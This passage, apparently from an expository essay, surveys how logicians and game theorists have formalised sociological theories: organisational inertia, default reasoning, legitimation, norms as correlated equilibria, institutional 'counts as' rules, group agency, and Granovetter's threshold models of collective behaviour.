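Most students therefore can't have based their confidence on the property that Parikh and Pauly identified. They may have trusted the university, thought that lotteries are fair by nature, or never heard of anyone being cheated. Interviews could show which, and also what the students meant by "fair". Students who don't know that an honest list serves them best may also submit a dishonest one and end up with a worse room, so a procedure that rewards honest lists doesn't guarantee that people submit them.

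Belief in a procedure can sometimes take the place of its correctness. Parikh describes two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange passwords. If either enters a wrong password, both of their files are destroyed. Each therefore has a reason not to send a false one, as long as the other would believe it and use it. Parikh points out the odd consequence that if both were convinced by the argument that the exchange is safe, it would be safe for them even if the argument contained a mistake.

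Stanford later gave up the Draw. Stanford (2009) had already set up a task force to simplify it, give students "a greater sense of fairness", and explain it better. Stanford's *ResX final report* (2019) recommended replacing it with a system that would keep students in the same neighbourhood for longer, with simplicity and fairness as its hallmarks. Under the system that followed, students typically spend all four years in one of eight neighbourhoods, according to Stanford Magazine's *Don't Cry for Me, Lagunita*.

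## Sociological theories rewritten in formal logic

Voting theory already had axioms when logicians became interested in it, but most sociological theories exist only as prose. A few scholars have rewritten some of these theories as formulas and checked whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Some of these scholars changed the logic when the prose did not fit it.

### Contradictions in society

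Marxists often describe capitalist society as full of contradictions, and a common objection is that only statements can contradict one another. In *Logic and Society* (1978), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used modal logic to explain what a social contradiction could be. If ◇ means "it is possible that", the following two formulas have different meanings:

- ∀x ◇Fx: for each person, it is possible that he or she is F.
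- ◇∀x Fx: it is possible that everyone is F at once.

Inferring the second formula from the first is the *fallacy of composition*. The example of two people in a room with one chair shows why the inference fails.

Elster's *counterfinality* requires that everyone act on a belief that could be true of any one of them but not of all. He took the word from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose example was Chinese peasants who cleared trees to gain farmland and caused floods that ruined it. Suppose three households share a hillside, and let F mean "gains land by clearing its own trees while the neighbours' trees hold the soil". For each household, there is a possible world in which it alone clears and F is true of it. There is no possible world in which F is true of all three, because each household's trees would have to be both cleared and standing. If each household acts on the expectation that F will be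 true of it, they all clear and the soil washes away.

Anyone who claims to have found such a contradiction must therefore show what F is, why each person could be F, and why all of them could not. But the logic does not include the fact that trees hold soil, or the reason the households expect their neighbours to leave theirs standing. A household that foresaw the flood might clear its trees anyway, because keeping its own few trees would not prevent it. Elster treats that case separately, as *suboptimality*. The hillside looks the same in both cases, so only evidence about what the households believed could distinguish the two.

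### Why inert organisations survive

Most later work of this kind has concerned *organisational ecology*, which the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman began in the 1970s. Many theorists explain the structure of firms and other organisations by how they adapt to their circumstances. Hannan and Freeman argued that organisations change slowly and at some risk, so a population of organisations changes mainly because some die and others replace them. In 1984 they gave an argument for this with explicit assumptions, which included these three:

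1. Selection favours organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions.
2. Reliability and accountability require a structure that the organisation can reproduce.
3. High reproducibility generates strong inertia.

They concluded that selection favours organisations with high inertia.

*A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology* (Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues, 1994) translated the theory into first-order logic. *A Logical Approach to Computational Theory Building* (Kamps, 2000) prints their premises, most of which compare any two organisations. For example, Assumption 1 becomes "if y is more reliable and accountable than x, y has a better chance of survival".

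The original argument turned out to be invalid. Assumptions 2 and 3 allow us to infer reproducibility from reliability and inertia from reproducibility, but the conclusion requires inferring reliability from inertia. If two organisations are equally reliable and have equally reproducible structures, but one is more inert because it has sunk more money into its buildings, the three assumptions do not imply that it is more likely to survive.

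Péli and colleagues repaired the argument by making the assumptions hold in both directions. For organisations that are not reorganising, greater inertia now implies greater reproducibility, which implies greater reliability, and so better survival. Kamps points out that this makes inertia, reproducibility and reliability equivalent, which Hannan and Freeman had not intended. It also means that sunk costs and internal politics cannot make one organisation more inert than another without also making its structure more reproducible, although in the theory both make organisations inflexible.

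The translation also needed twelve background premises that readers of the English text would supply without noticing. For example, an organisation cannot be reorganising and not reorganising at the same time, and every organisation has some degree of inertia.

Kamps gave these premises to a program that derives consequences automatically. It produced seventeen theorems, twelve more than are in the original text. One was that larger organisations have better chances of survival, at least if they are of the same class and not reorganising. Hannan and Freeman had listed something similar as an assumption. Another, surprising theorem, proved in four steps, was that an organisation cannot shrink unless it is reorganising.

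1. As long as an organisation is not reorganising, its reproducibility increases with time.
2. Its inertia therefore increases too.
3. Larger organisations of the same class are more inert.
4. If the organisation had been larger last year, it would have been more inert last year, which contradicts step 2.

Kamps concluded that the theory is less general than it looked, because any organisation that shrinks must count as reorganising. By that standard, a shop reorganises if it does not replace a retiring cashier. Another response would be to change the assumption that inertia increases with size. In English, this is most naturally read as a comparison between different organisations. The formula covers any two organisations at any two dates, so it also compares an organisation with its own past, and the proof depends on that comparison.

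In *Back to inertia*, Péli, Pólos and Hannan (2000) criticised the formalisation that Péli had helped to write. They judged it by its desirability and its faithfulness to the original, and found that it failed. They offered two replacements, which both derive the inertia theorem from much weaker premises and use only what is in the original text. The two interpret the accumulation of inertia differently and, with a few plausible sociological assumptions added, have opposite implications for how an organisation's risk of dying changes with age. Both fit the text, so rereading it would not help a reader choose between them. *Back to inertia* concludes that even faithful formalisation ordinarily involves "implicit theory building".

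### Organisations that act

James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) is about the deliberate adaptation that organisational ecologists play down. Thompson argues that organisations try to protect their central work from an uncertain environment. A factory may keep stocks of parts so that a late delivery does not stop the line, forecast changes it cannot absorb, or offer discounts in slack months to smooth demand.

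"Try to" is difficult to express in a language that describes only facts. In 1996 Michael Masuch and Zhisheng Huang therefore rewrote part of the book in a multi-agent action logic. Like the logics of programs that Parikh adapted for games, it can express what will be true after an action, but it also has operators for what agents believe and prefer. It can therefore describe an organisation that chooses an action because it prefers the result it expects, even if that expectation is wrong.

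Jaap Kamps and the logician László Pólos reconstructed Thompson's argument in first-order logic instead. They connected its propositions through the aim of reducing uncertainty, then extended the argument beyond the book to negotiation and "atomic" organisations. First-order logic represents attempts and aims less directly, but it works with off-the-shelf software. A theorem prover searches for a derivation of a conclusion, and a model generator searches for a small imaginary world in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the generator finds one, the conclusion does not follow, and the theorist can decide whether the counterexample describes a possible organisation or exposes a premise that everyone had taken for granted.

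### Generalisations with exceptions

Before logicians took up the question, sociologists already disagreed about how age affects an organisation's risk of dying. Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations are at greater risk because their members have to learn their jobs, invent their roles and cooperate with strangers, and because the organisations have few outside allies. Many early studies found that risk falls with age. Others found that it rises at first and falls later, perhaps because new organisations can live for a while on the money and goodwill they started with. More than half of the studies that also took size into account found that risk rises with age. Old organisations may be at greater risk because they no longer suit their environment, their routines have deteriorated, or they have run out of new contacts to make.

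In first-order logic, "older organisations have a lower risk" means that every older organisation does, so at most one of these generalisations can be true. Hannan tried in 1998 to combine the arguments for them in that logic, and integrated two of the three. But sociologists usually allow for exceptions. Pólos and Hannan (2004), in *A Logic for Theories in Flux*, point out that nobody would call Stinchcombe's claim false because of one population in which young organisations did better. Many stylized facts also allow for exceptions. For example, one war between democracies would not refute the claim that they rarely fight each other.

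Classical logic is *monotonic*, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Pólos and Hannan (2000) argue in *Reasoning with Partial Knowledge* that sociologists reason differently, and illustrate this with a standard example. Birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so we expect Tweety to fly. When we learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are birds that do not fly, we withdraw the conclusion but keep the rule about birds. A logic that permits this is *nonmonotonic*, and the rules it uses, which apply unless something overrides them, are *defaults*.

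The logic that Pólos and Hannan developed resolves conflicts as follows:

- If two rules conflict and one is more specific, the more specific rule prevails.
- If neither is more specific, neither conclusion follows.

Their example of the second case is Dick, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are doves and Republicans are hawks, we should not conclude anything about Dick's views on war.

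The same method lets the rules about age coexist. Suppose older organisations normally have a lower risk of dying, but older organisations in fast-changing industries normally have a higher one. We then expect an old organisation of unknown type to have a lower risk and an old software firm to have a higher one. Pólos and Hannan also require the difference in specificity to hold in every possible world that the available evidence leaves open, so it is not enough that all the old firms in today's sample happen to be in fast-changing industries.

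Their language marks causal rules with an operator for "normally" and conclusions derived from those rules with one for "presumably". We cannot treat a "presumably" conclusion as a fact and draw further conclusions from it, because new information may overturn it. If we presume that a young firm is at high risk and then learn that it has a rich parent company, we have to withdraw that conclusion and anything we inferred from it.

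This makes theories harder to refute. Pólos and Hannan compare their approach with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science, in which researchers protect the core of a theory with auxiliary assumptions. If a revolution wipes out all the older organisations in a country, sociologists can reasonably set the case aside as a historical accident. Systematic exceptions are more serious, and Pólos and Hannan expect them to lead to new rules. But in their account, theorists never delete a causal rule, even when more specific rules partly override it. A rule could gather so many exceptions that it no longer predicted anything, and someone would still have to decide when to abandon it.

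Defaults also suit theories of social roles. *The Logic of Role Theory* (James Montgomery, 2005) reconstructs role theory in a standard nonmonotonic logic and deals with role conflict and the stability of people's self-concepts. Suppose Ann is the workers' safety officer as well as their shop steward. Stewards normally join a walkout, and safety officers normally stay with the machines. She is in the same position as Dick, because neither role is a special case of the other. Some default logics give her two coherent sets of expectations, one for each role, instead of none. That seems a better description of someone who feels torn, though it does not predict what she will do.

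### Seeing and taking for granted

Beliefs cause a separate problem for first-order logic. If two names refer to the same thing, we can swap them in a first-order sentence without changing whether it is true. But someone may believe that Superman is faster than a bullet without believing the same of Clark Kent. Logicians call contexts like this *intensional*. In *Modal Constructions in Sociological Arguments*, Pólos, Hannan and Hsu (2009) count two American breweries, Anchor and Sierra Nevada, as microbreweries. In their example, John may believe that Anchor is a microbrewery without believing the same of Sierra Nevada, although both statements are true.

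The possible-worlds models used for knowledge in games can handle this. Pólos and colleagues went further and replaced the single belief operator with three, for what a person perceives, takes for granted and believes. Each has its own set of accessible worlds, and three principles connect them:

- People believe what they perceive.
- People believe what they take for granted, unless they perceive the opposite.
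- Every belief is either perceived or taken for granted.

For example, John may see a brewery's name and label in a bar and take it for granted that the beer comes from small batches. If he visits and sees a vast automated plant, he stops believing this. Another drinker may hold the same belief because she has seen the small batches herself. A standard belief operator would represent both beliefs the same way, but a sociologist may want to know which drinker has checked.

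Perception and taking for granted also differ in how long they last. Pólos and colleagues assume that nobody can watch something without interruption, and derive that perception can produce a lasting belief only by changing what a person takes for granted. If the woman who saw the brewery last year still believes it brews in small batches, that is because she now takes it for granted.

They use this to define *legitimation*, the process by which a kind of organisation comes to seem a natural part of the social world. Members of an audience, such as beer drinkers, apply labels to producers. Behind each label is a *schema*, a list of features that something with this label should have. People rarely check the whole list. They check a part of it, the *test code*, and if the producer passes, they assume that the rest is in order. If the schema has I features and the shortest test that satisfies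 a person has J, the degree to which that person takes the label for granted is

(I − J) / I

If a label has ten features, someone who needs to see two of them scores 0.8, someone who needs only the label scores 1, and someone who checks all ten scores 0. The label's degree of legitimation is the average of these scores, taken first over the producers to whom each person applies the label and then over the audience. The formula gives every feature equal weight.

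With this definition, researchers know what to measure. It also connects legitimation with typecasting, which sociologists have studied among film actors. Once people accept a producer as a full member of a familiar category, they treat their assumptions about it as fact, which affects whether they accept it as a member of another category. A brewery with a label that everyone takes for granted may therefore find it harder to enter a market whose customers expect different things. Researchers could test whether the difficulty grows as the label becomes more familiar.

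But the definition leaves out approval. If people who hear a lender called a "loan shark" assume everything else about the lender without checking, then by this measure loan sharks are highly legitimate, though many sociologists would say they are only well known.

Pólos and colleagues chose modal logic partly because they feared that in many formalisations the insights that make a theory appealing are "washed away". Their own principles show that a richer language does not remove this risk. Suppose John sees that a brewery is small, which he had not assumed, and takes for granted that it uses traditional methods, which he has not seen. He believes both things, so in these models he must also believe the single statement "it is small and uses traditional methods". But the last of the three principles rules out this belief, because he has neither perceived the whole statement nor taken all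 of it for granted.

So the model excludes John's ordinary state of mind. At any moment, a person must either perceive everything they believe or take all of it for granted. But the account of legitimation requires people to perceive a few features and assume the others. John can do this only if he also takes for granted what he has just seen, which blurs the distinction that the operators were meant to draw. A weaker principle, that every belief must follow from what the person perceives and takes for granted together, would avoid the problem. The difficulty would probably have been harder to notice in prose, because "beliefs come from perceptions or assumptions" seems reasonable until someone applies it to a conjunction.

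Models of this kind also require a lot of information. Pólos and colleagues consider a case with three yes-or-no facts, which give eight possible worlds. Knowing one thing that a person believes still leaves 5,764,801 ways to specify which worlds her beliefs make accessible from each world. A report of what she perceives reduces the number to 6,561. Interviews can therefore rule out many models of a person's beliefs but will rarely identify a single one.

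### Who has used these methods

Hage's *Formal Theory in Sociology* (1994), published in the same year as Péli and colleagues' formalisation, collects essays on why the discipline had resisted such work. Its first part is titled "The Demise of Theory Construction". Mathematical sociology had attracted much attention in the 1960s and early 1970s, but interest then faded. Kamps gives several explanations. Many sociologists seemed content with simple theories, and many mathematical models came from other disciplines and had little to do with the theories sociologists already held. Mathematicians also had to invent precise quantities missing from the original prose, and theorists stopped paying attention when the results no longer resembled the theories.

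An anonymous reviewer quoted by Kamps gave a less flattering reason: ambiguous theories lead to long series of inconclusive tests, which bring theorists citations, so they have little incentive to welcome a method that exposes flaws. Kamps hoped that logic would do better than the earlier mathematics, because a formula can remain as general as the sentence it translates and because the new formalisers began with sociology's own theories.

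The method has had some success since then, mostly within one circle of collaborators. Masuch co-supervised Kamps's thesis, and Hannan and Pólos were on its examining committee. In 2007 Hannan, Pólos and Glenn Carroll published *Logics of Organization Theory*. It combines defaults and the theory of legitimation with fuzzy sets, which allow a producer to belong to a category to some degree. Hannan writes in *Research*, an account of his career, that theory and formalisation became the centre of his work from 2000 onward. His list of papers on formal languages for sociology ends in 2010.

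A later paper, *Fit by founding, fit by adjustment*, uses logic to refine the concepts of adaptation and environmental change, reconciling the inertia theory with the "Red Queen" theory, in which existing organisations do adapt. Boone and Péli (2016), in *Globalization and variants of local adaptation*, apply symbolic logic to how places respond to globalisation. Péli, who had been formalising organisational theories since the early 1990s, worked on both papers.

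Some of the later work also relies more on measurement. In *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2015), Gaël Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos represent an organisation as a point in a space of architectural features and define inertia through distances in that space. They illustrate the approach by reanalysing data on biotechnology firms' patents.

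## Where the players, rules and preferences come from

The model of the strike starts with four workers, two options for each and a threshold of three. A sociologist might want to explain each of these, including why the law treats four people leaving together as a strike but one person leaving as absence, and how Ann became willing to walk out with two colleagues but not with one. These questions concern how social conditions shape individuals, which is the downward arrow in Coleman's diagram. Logics of games take the results of that process as given.

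Some sociologists have responded by redefining what a game is. Game theorists reply that norms and institutions can be understood as features of games. Logicians have built special languages for describing institutions and groups.

### Games made of roles

Burns, Roszkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Paradigm Shift in Game Theory*, object that the players of classical game theory are strangers to one another. They have no roles, no morality and no power to change the game, and each pursues a single kind of gain. The sociologist Tom Burns has worked on an alternative since the 1970s. In its formal version, a game at time t consists of the players' roles and some general rules R, and each role consists of five bundles of rules:

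G(t) = (ROLE₁, …, ROLEₖ; R)

ROLEᵢ = (MODEL, VALUE, ACT, J, DET)

- MODEL contains the player's beliefs about the situation, which may be false.
- VALUE contains the player's values and norms, which may conflict.
- ACT is a repertoire of strategies, routines and rituals.
- J contains the rules by which the player judges what is true or appropriate.
- DET contains the player's ways of arriving at an action.

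The standard definition of a game has something like ACT, and epistemic models add part of MODEL. VALUE replaces the single ranking of outcomes. DET has no counterpart, because game theorists usually assume that everyone picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Burns and colleagues distinguish three ways of acting: following a rule, choosing among given options, and constructing a new option. A player who is choosing compares the expected qualities of each option with those a norm prescribes, and takes the closest match. Maximising a payoff is a special case of this kind of choice.

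The difference matters in the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. According to Burns and colleagues, close friends cooperate fairly readily, enemies expect betrayal, and both sides in a hierarchy may accept an outcome that favours the superior. Their evidence includes William Foote Whyte's *Street Corner Society* (1943), a study of a group of young men who bowled together. Members of low standing lost to members of high standing, even when they were clearly the better bowlers.

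Part of this objection targets an assumption that game theorists do not need, since preferences can concern anything, including a friend's welfare. If a bowler would rather keep his place in the group than win, losing is his best move. Burns and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that adding morality to a player's preferences does not specify which moral rule applies in which situation. This is the stronger part of their case. A ranking that puts "lose to the leader" first only restates what Whyte saw, whereas the bowler's position in the group explains why his ranking differs from the leader's and suggests what would change it. But the role explains the behaviour only if there is independent evidence for the role, which Whyte had from spending years with the group.

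Other sociologists apply the idea of a game still more widely, to book clubs, markets and presidential elections. Their analyses add the symbols through which players understand what they are doing, the objects they use, and the game's own time and place. They also distinguish a game's goal from a player's motives for joining, since someone may attend a church youth group mainly to meet attractive people. And they study unintended outcomes. In 1925 football's lawmakers changed the offside rule so that an attacker needed two opponents, instead of three, between himself and the goal line. Goals in the English Football League rose from 4,700 to 6,373 in a season, as the lawmakers had hoped, but teams also began to use their wingers more.

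This vocabulary suits Peter Blau's *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), which describes an American employment agency that began to count how many people each official placed in jobs. Officials in one section hid vacancies from one another to raise their own scores, while those in another developed norms against competing and kept cooperating. The cooperative section was more productive. Blau attributed its cooperation to a supervisor who put less weight on the statistics, a professional code the officials already had, and safer jobs. A game theorist could describe the first section as a prisoner's dilemma. But we need the history that gave the second section's members different preferences and expectations to explain why they weren't in one, or why they escaped it. Blau explained this without any general theory of social games, so the vocabulary is useful mainly as a checklist of things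 to look for.

### Norms as signals

In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis (2010) gives the best-developed reply from game theory. He accepts that classical theorists neglected norms and blames this on their attachment to the Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two people want the same piece of land, which is worth 4 to each of them. Each can fight or give way.

| | Other fights | Other gives way |
|---|---|---|
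| You fight | −1 | 4 |
| You give way | 0 | 2 |

If nothing distinguishes the two people, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is one in which each fights with probability 2/3. Each then averages only 2/3, because they often injure each other. Now suppose both know who reached the land first, and there is a norm that the first arrival fights and the latecomer gives way. Neither gains by breaking the norm if the other follows it, because a first arrival who gave way would get 2 instead of 4, and a latecomer who fought would get −1 instead of 0. If each is equally likely to arrive first, each averages 2.

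In a *correlated equilibrium*, a signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. A traffic light is one such signal. Gintis gives social norms this role, calling the norm a choreographer and treating it as an extra player who moves first. The same basic game can have many choreographers, so a society's norms can be much richer than the underlying games.

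The idea also fits the epistemic models used for games. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if all players are rational and share a *common prior*, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. Players share a common prior if they all assign the same probabilities to the possible worlds before anyone receives private information. Gintis thinks that a shared culture supplies it. He concedes that people who disagree fundamentally about how their society works "do not dance to a choreographer's instructions". This seriously limits the idea's use in studying a strike, because managers and workers may disagree in this way.

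Gintis hopes that his analysis can become the core of a general theory of how people interact, and he developed it in a book meant to unify the behavioural sciences. *Homo Socialis* (2015) proposes it as an analytical core for sociology and says that humans have "the capacity to construct novel games". This version of game theory therefore allows for the creativity that Burns and colleagues find missing in the classical one.

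In one game, a couple want to spend an evening together, but he prefers one entertainment and she prefers another. If they go together, the one who gets their favourite receives 2 and the other receives 1. If they go separately, both receive nothing. "The man decides" is a stable norm, since the woman would get 0 instead of 1 by going elsewhere. "The woman decides" is just as stable, and tossing a coin would give each of them 1.5 on average. The theory explains how any of these norms can last once people expect it, but not why a society has the first rather than the second, which a sociologist of gender would want to know.

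Explaining why people follow norms against their own interest takes a further assumption. In another of Gintis's examples, a police officer receives a reward for filing an accurate report on a criminal, but filing may mean giving up a bribe the criminal has offered. If the reward is worth 10 and the bribe 14, a selfish officer takes the bribe. If officers have internalised a police culture of honesty, and obeying it is worth 5 to them, the officer files the report, because 10 + 5 is more than 14. Gintis calls this a normative predisposition and suggests that humans evolved it through the interaction of genes and culture. That may explain why people can internalise norms at all, but a historian or sociologist would still have to explain why honesty is worth 5 rather than 2 to the officers of a particular police force.

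Lahno (2016) goes further in *Norms as Equilibria*, arguing that a pure theory of rational choice cannot in principle fully explain why norms motivate people. People contest norms, and Gintis himself concedes that game theorists cannot yet explain the collective action and individual heroism to which he attributes shifts from one equilibrium to another.

### Rules in equilibrium

Many social scientists define institutions as rules, but some rules are ignored, and others are followed in a form that differs from the written one. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, use the example of American roads with a limit of 65 miles per hour, where many people drive at up to 75. The police rarely bother anyone below that speed, and drivers know it. The effective rule is the one that drivers and police both have reason to follow.

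Stable behaviour is not enough to make an institution either. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for sunlit patches of forest floor, where they mate. The male already in a patch nearly always keeps it after a brief skirmish, just as the norm about land prescribes. Yet butterflies have no institution of property, because they cannot adopt any other arrangement. Humans can represent the pattern in words or symbols, and can invent a different one. Hindriks and Guala therefore define institutions as rules in equilibrium. The players face a coordination problem with more than one solution, condition their actions on a shared signal, and represent the resulting pattern as a rule.

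This account is meant to absorb a rival one. The philosopher John Searle distinguishes *regulative rules*, which tell people what to do, from *constitutive rules* of the form "X counts as Y in context C", which create things such as money and marriage. Hindriks and Guala argue that constitutive rules are only a convenient way of writing regulative ones. They start from this rule:

- Whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use.

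Then they introduce the word "property" and split the rule in two:

- If someone first occupies a piece of land, it is their property.
- If a piece of land is someone's property, they have the right to use it.

The two new rules lead to the same behaviour as the old one, so the word only saves effort. It can save a lot, because "property" may stand for dozens of rules at once.

Critics who regard constitutive rules as basic reply that regulative rules and equilibria are too little to start from. One problem is that the strategies in the land game are only "use the land if you came first, and otherwise leave it", while the rule that Hindriks and Guala split in two already mentions a *right*. A right, unlike a mere regularity, gives its holder grounds to complain when someone violates it. The word "property" may be dispensable, but the step from a habit to a right comes before that word is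 introduced, and the equilibrium does not account for that step.

In *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, Binmore (2015) considers Lewis's equilibrium theory of convention fundamental and prefers Nash equilibrium to correlated equilibrium.

The economist Cyril Hédoin tries to build rule-following into game-theoretic models. *Accounting for constitutive rules in game theory* (Hédoin 2015) compares three ways in which game theorists treat rules: as regularities in behaviour, as expectations about what people ought to do, and as signals that correlate actions. Hédoin concludes that only the last two can make sense of constitutive rules, and only if game theorists give up a purely individualistic view. *Institutions, Rule-Following and Game Theory* (Hédoin 2017) then defines an institution as a rule-governed game whose players share certain forms of practical reasoning. His conditions for this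 are common understanding, minimal awareness and minimal practical rationality.

Suppose someone hangs a red flag on a factory gate, and everybody sees it and sees the others seeing it. The flag is then common knowledge. The experienced workers conclude that a meeting is starting, but a newcomer with the same view of the gate concludes nothing. To model the experienced workers, we have to specify what they see, what they infer from the flag, and that they expect one another to make the same inference. Hédoin's approach allows for this, but a researcher still has to find out how these workers came to reason alike.

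### "Counts as" and acceptance

Logicians have approached institutions more directly, by giving "counts as" its own symbol. In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced the formula A ⇒ₛ B, which means that A counts as B in institution s. They used it to analyse *institutional power*, the power to change people's legal or official position by performing the right act. If Ann is the elected steward, her signature on a wage agreement counts in labour law as the union's consent. Ben can also sign, and in coalition logic both can make "I have signed" true, but his signature doesn't count as the union's consent and commits nobody.

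Let Dₛ mean "it is settled in institution s that". A central principle of the logic is:

(A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

If Ann's signature counts as the union's consent, and it is settled in labour law that she signed, then it is also settled in labour law that the union has consented. It does not follow that the members will honour the agreement. The logic also does not determine whose signature counts, so the modeller has to supply the "counts as" rules and the fact that Ann holds the office. Most of the sociology concerns where these inputs come from, such as how stewards acquired their powers and why employers recognise them.

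One answer is that the rules exist because members accept them. Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin, Benoit Gaudou and Andreas Herzig developed this idea in their logic of acceptance in 2009. Its main operator can be written Acc(C, x) φ, meaning that the people in group C accept φ while they act together as members of institution x. Acceptance differs from belief, since a defence lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty. Whatever all the members of an institution accept as members is true for that institution. "A counts as B in x" then means, roughly, that the members of x accept "if A, then B" as members, although people elsewhere need not.

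One valid inference runs from groups to their parts. If B is a subgroup of C, then:

Acc(C, x) φ → Acc(B, x) φ

This holds provided that C does act together in x. For example, if the four workers accept, as members of the union, that Ann's signature binds them, then Ben and Cara accept it as members too. The converse fails, since Ben and Cara may accept something that Dan does not.

The logic of acceptance takes the explanation one step further back than a bare list of rules, because it bases an institution on its members' attitudes. But it still takes the list of institutions as fixed and does not explain why people accept what they accept. Acceptance out of fear, habit or conviction would have the same formula. Hindriks and Guala suggest that people's preferences, expectations and common knowledge might together amount to collective acceptance. If so, the logic of acceptance would describe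 from the members' point of view what a theory of equilibrium describes from an observer's. But someone watching the lawyer in court could not tell from her conduct whether she accepted her client's innocence to keep her job or because she believed in the right to a defence.

### Groups that hold views and act

People often speak of what a committee thinks or what a union did. With majority voting, a group can accept p and accept q while rejecting "p and q", as in the strike committee discussed earlier. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, starts from a US Supreme Court case of this kind, *Arizona v. Fulminante*. Legal doctrine entitled the defendant to a new trial if the police had coerced his confession and the confession had affected the verdict. In a version with three of the nine justices, one accepts both conditions, one only the first and one only the second.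 Majorities therefore accept each condition, everyone accepts the doctrine, and a majority rejects a new trial. By ordinary logic, the court's judgments are inconsistent even though each justice's are consistent.

Porello keeps majority voting, which the usual remedy gives up, and changes the logic instead. He uses *linear logic*, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. It keeps track of how often a proof uses each assumption, and it splits "and" into two operators. When Porello applies them to groups, φ ⊗ ψ needs one majority for φ and possibly a different one for ψ, while φ & ψ needs a single majority that supports both. If γ leads to φ and δ leads to ψ, then γ ⊗ δ leads to φ ⊗ ψ. The corresponding rule for & requires the same assumption to lead to both φ and ψ.

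In the court, the majorities for the two conditions support only the ⊗ statement, since only one justice accepts both. If the doctrine requires the & statement, nothing follows about a new trial and the contradiction disappears. Whether the doctrine does require it is a legal question that the logic doesn't settle. The model also takes as given the group's members, the propositions they vote on and the majority rule. This is reasonable for a court, because a constitution and some statutes settle who belongs and how they vote, but a social movement usually has no settled membership or voting rule.

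Logics of action raise a different problem about groups, which is how to identify the group that did something, such as the three people who lifted a piano. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) argues that existing logics handle this unsatisfactorily. Some imply that when a group brings something about, every larger group containing it does too, even if the extra members took no part, while others imply that no larger group ever does.

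Troquard's alternative depends on who helps whom. Let Eᵢφ mean that i brings about φ, and Tryᵢφ that i tries to. Then i successfully assists j in achieving φ if:

Eᵢ(Tryⱼφ → φ) ∧ Tryⱼφ

In other words, i makes it the case that φ comes about if j tries, and j does try. Whatever anyone brings about is true, so φ is true if j tries. Since j does try, φ is true, though neither i nor j need have brought it about individually.

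A group acts cohesively if the right pattern of assistance holds among its parts. For three people to lift a piano together, each has to help the other two. That means all three try to lift it, and each makes sure that the piano goes up if the other two try. Troquard also analyses the running joke in the comic strip *Peanuts* where Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown to kick and snatches it away as he reaches it. Charlie tries, but Lucy does not make sure that the ball is kicked if he tries, so the pair does not bring about the kick.

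Troquard leaves the designer of each application to decide which patterns of assistance make a group cohesive, such as whether everyone in a group of three must help everyone else or whether a chain is enough. In a workplace, such a pattern might reflect kinship, old favours or years on the same shift. The logic can be used to state exactly what difference each pattern makes to collective action, but a sociologist would still have to find out which patterns exist and why some workforces have none.

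### A larger game

Game theorists can respond to all these gaps by modelling another game, such as one in which the rules of the first are made. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle 2016) contrasts two views of institutions. The economist Douglass North takes the rules as given and looks for the equilibria that follow, while Andrew Schotter and Randall Calvert treat the rules as part of a more inclusive equilibrium. Similarly, *A friendly remark on the article by Hindriks and Guala* (2015) treats rules as summaries of how people play a larger "societal game".

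Burns and colleagues treat the prisoner's dilemma as a game with three players, the third being the district attorney, who sets up the situation. Suppose the evidence alone would send each prisoner to jail for one year. The attorney can offer a deal in which a prisoner who confesses alone goes free while the other gets ten years, and each gets five if both confess. Without the deal, the sentences total two years. With it, each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, and when both confess the total is ten. An attorney who wants long sentences will offer the deal. The three-player game therefore treats the dilemma, which the two-player game takes as given, as a result of the attorney's choice.

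This answers the objection for this case, but the larger game has its own givens: the attorney's wish for long sentences, the legal power to bargain over them, and a police force that keeps the prisoners in separate rooms. A model of the legislature that granted the power would also have to specify its members' seats, votes and aims. Similarly, if the four workers vote on whether a strike should need two votes or three, they first need a rule for that vote.

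Such explanations can still be valuable despite the regress, because every explanation starts somewhere. A sociologist who explains Ann's threshold by the history of her union also takes the union for granted. A regress can also end in a situation without rules if a practice such as "first come, first served" spreads by trial and error, as butterflies show is possible. But by Hindriks and Guala's definition, human institutions also require people who can represent the practice in symbols, so a shared language must already exist.

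Preferences are harder to explain with a larger game. A modeller can write one in which everyone's threshold falls from three to two after a successful walkout, but that fall is an assumption of the model. The evidence for it has to come from studies of how strikes affect the people who take part.

A larger game also needs a complete list of actions, including those that players will think of only later. In the winter of 1936–37, car workers in Flint, Michigan, stopped production at General Motors by staying inside the plants. In a game where the only options are to walk out or stay at work, no player can do this. A modeller who knows about Flint can add "sit down and occupy the factory" to the larger game, but only because workers had already thought of it.

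## From individual moves to patterns in a population

Even if we knew exactly what everyone in a population wanted, and where those wants came from, we might still be unable to say what they would do together. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, set aside how people come to have their preferences, because he thought there would be "a great deal to be done" even after sociologists had answered that question. The remaining work concerns the upward arrow in Coleman's diagram, which runs from many people's actions to a social outcome.

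### Two nearly identical crowds

Granovetter imagines a hundred people standing in a square where a riot might start. He defines a person's threshold as the number of *others* who must be rioting before that person joins. (The workers' thresholds of three included the worker, so by this definition they are two.) One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

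If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the window breaks as before, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a "crowd of radicals" for the first event and a "demented troublemaker" for the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

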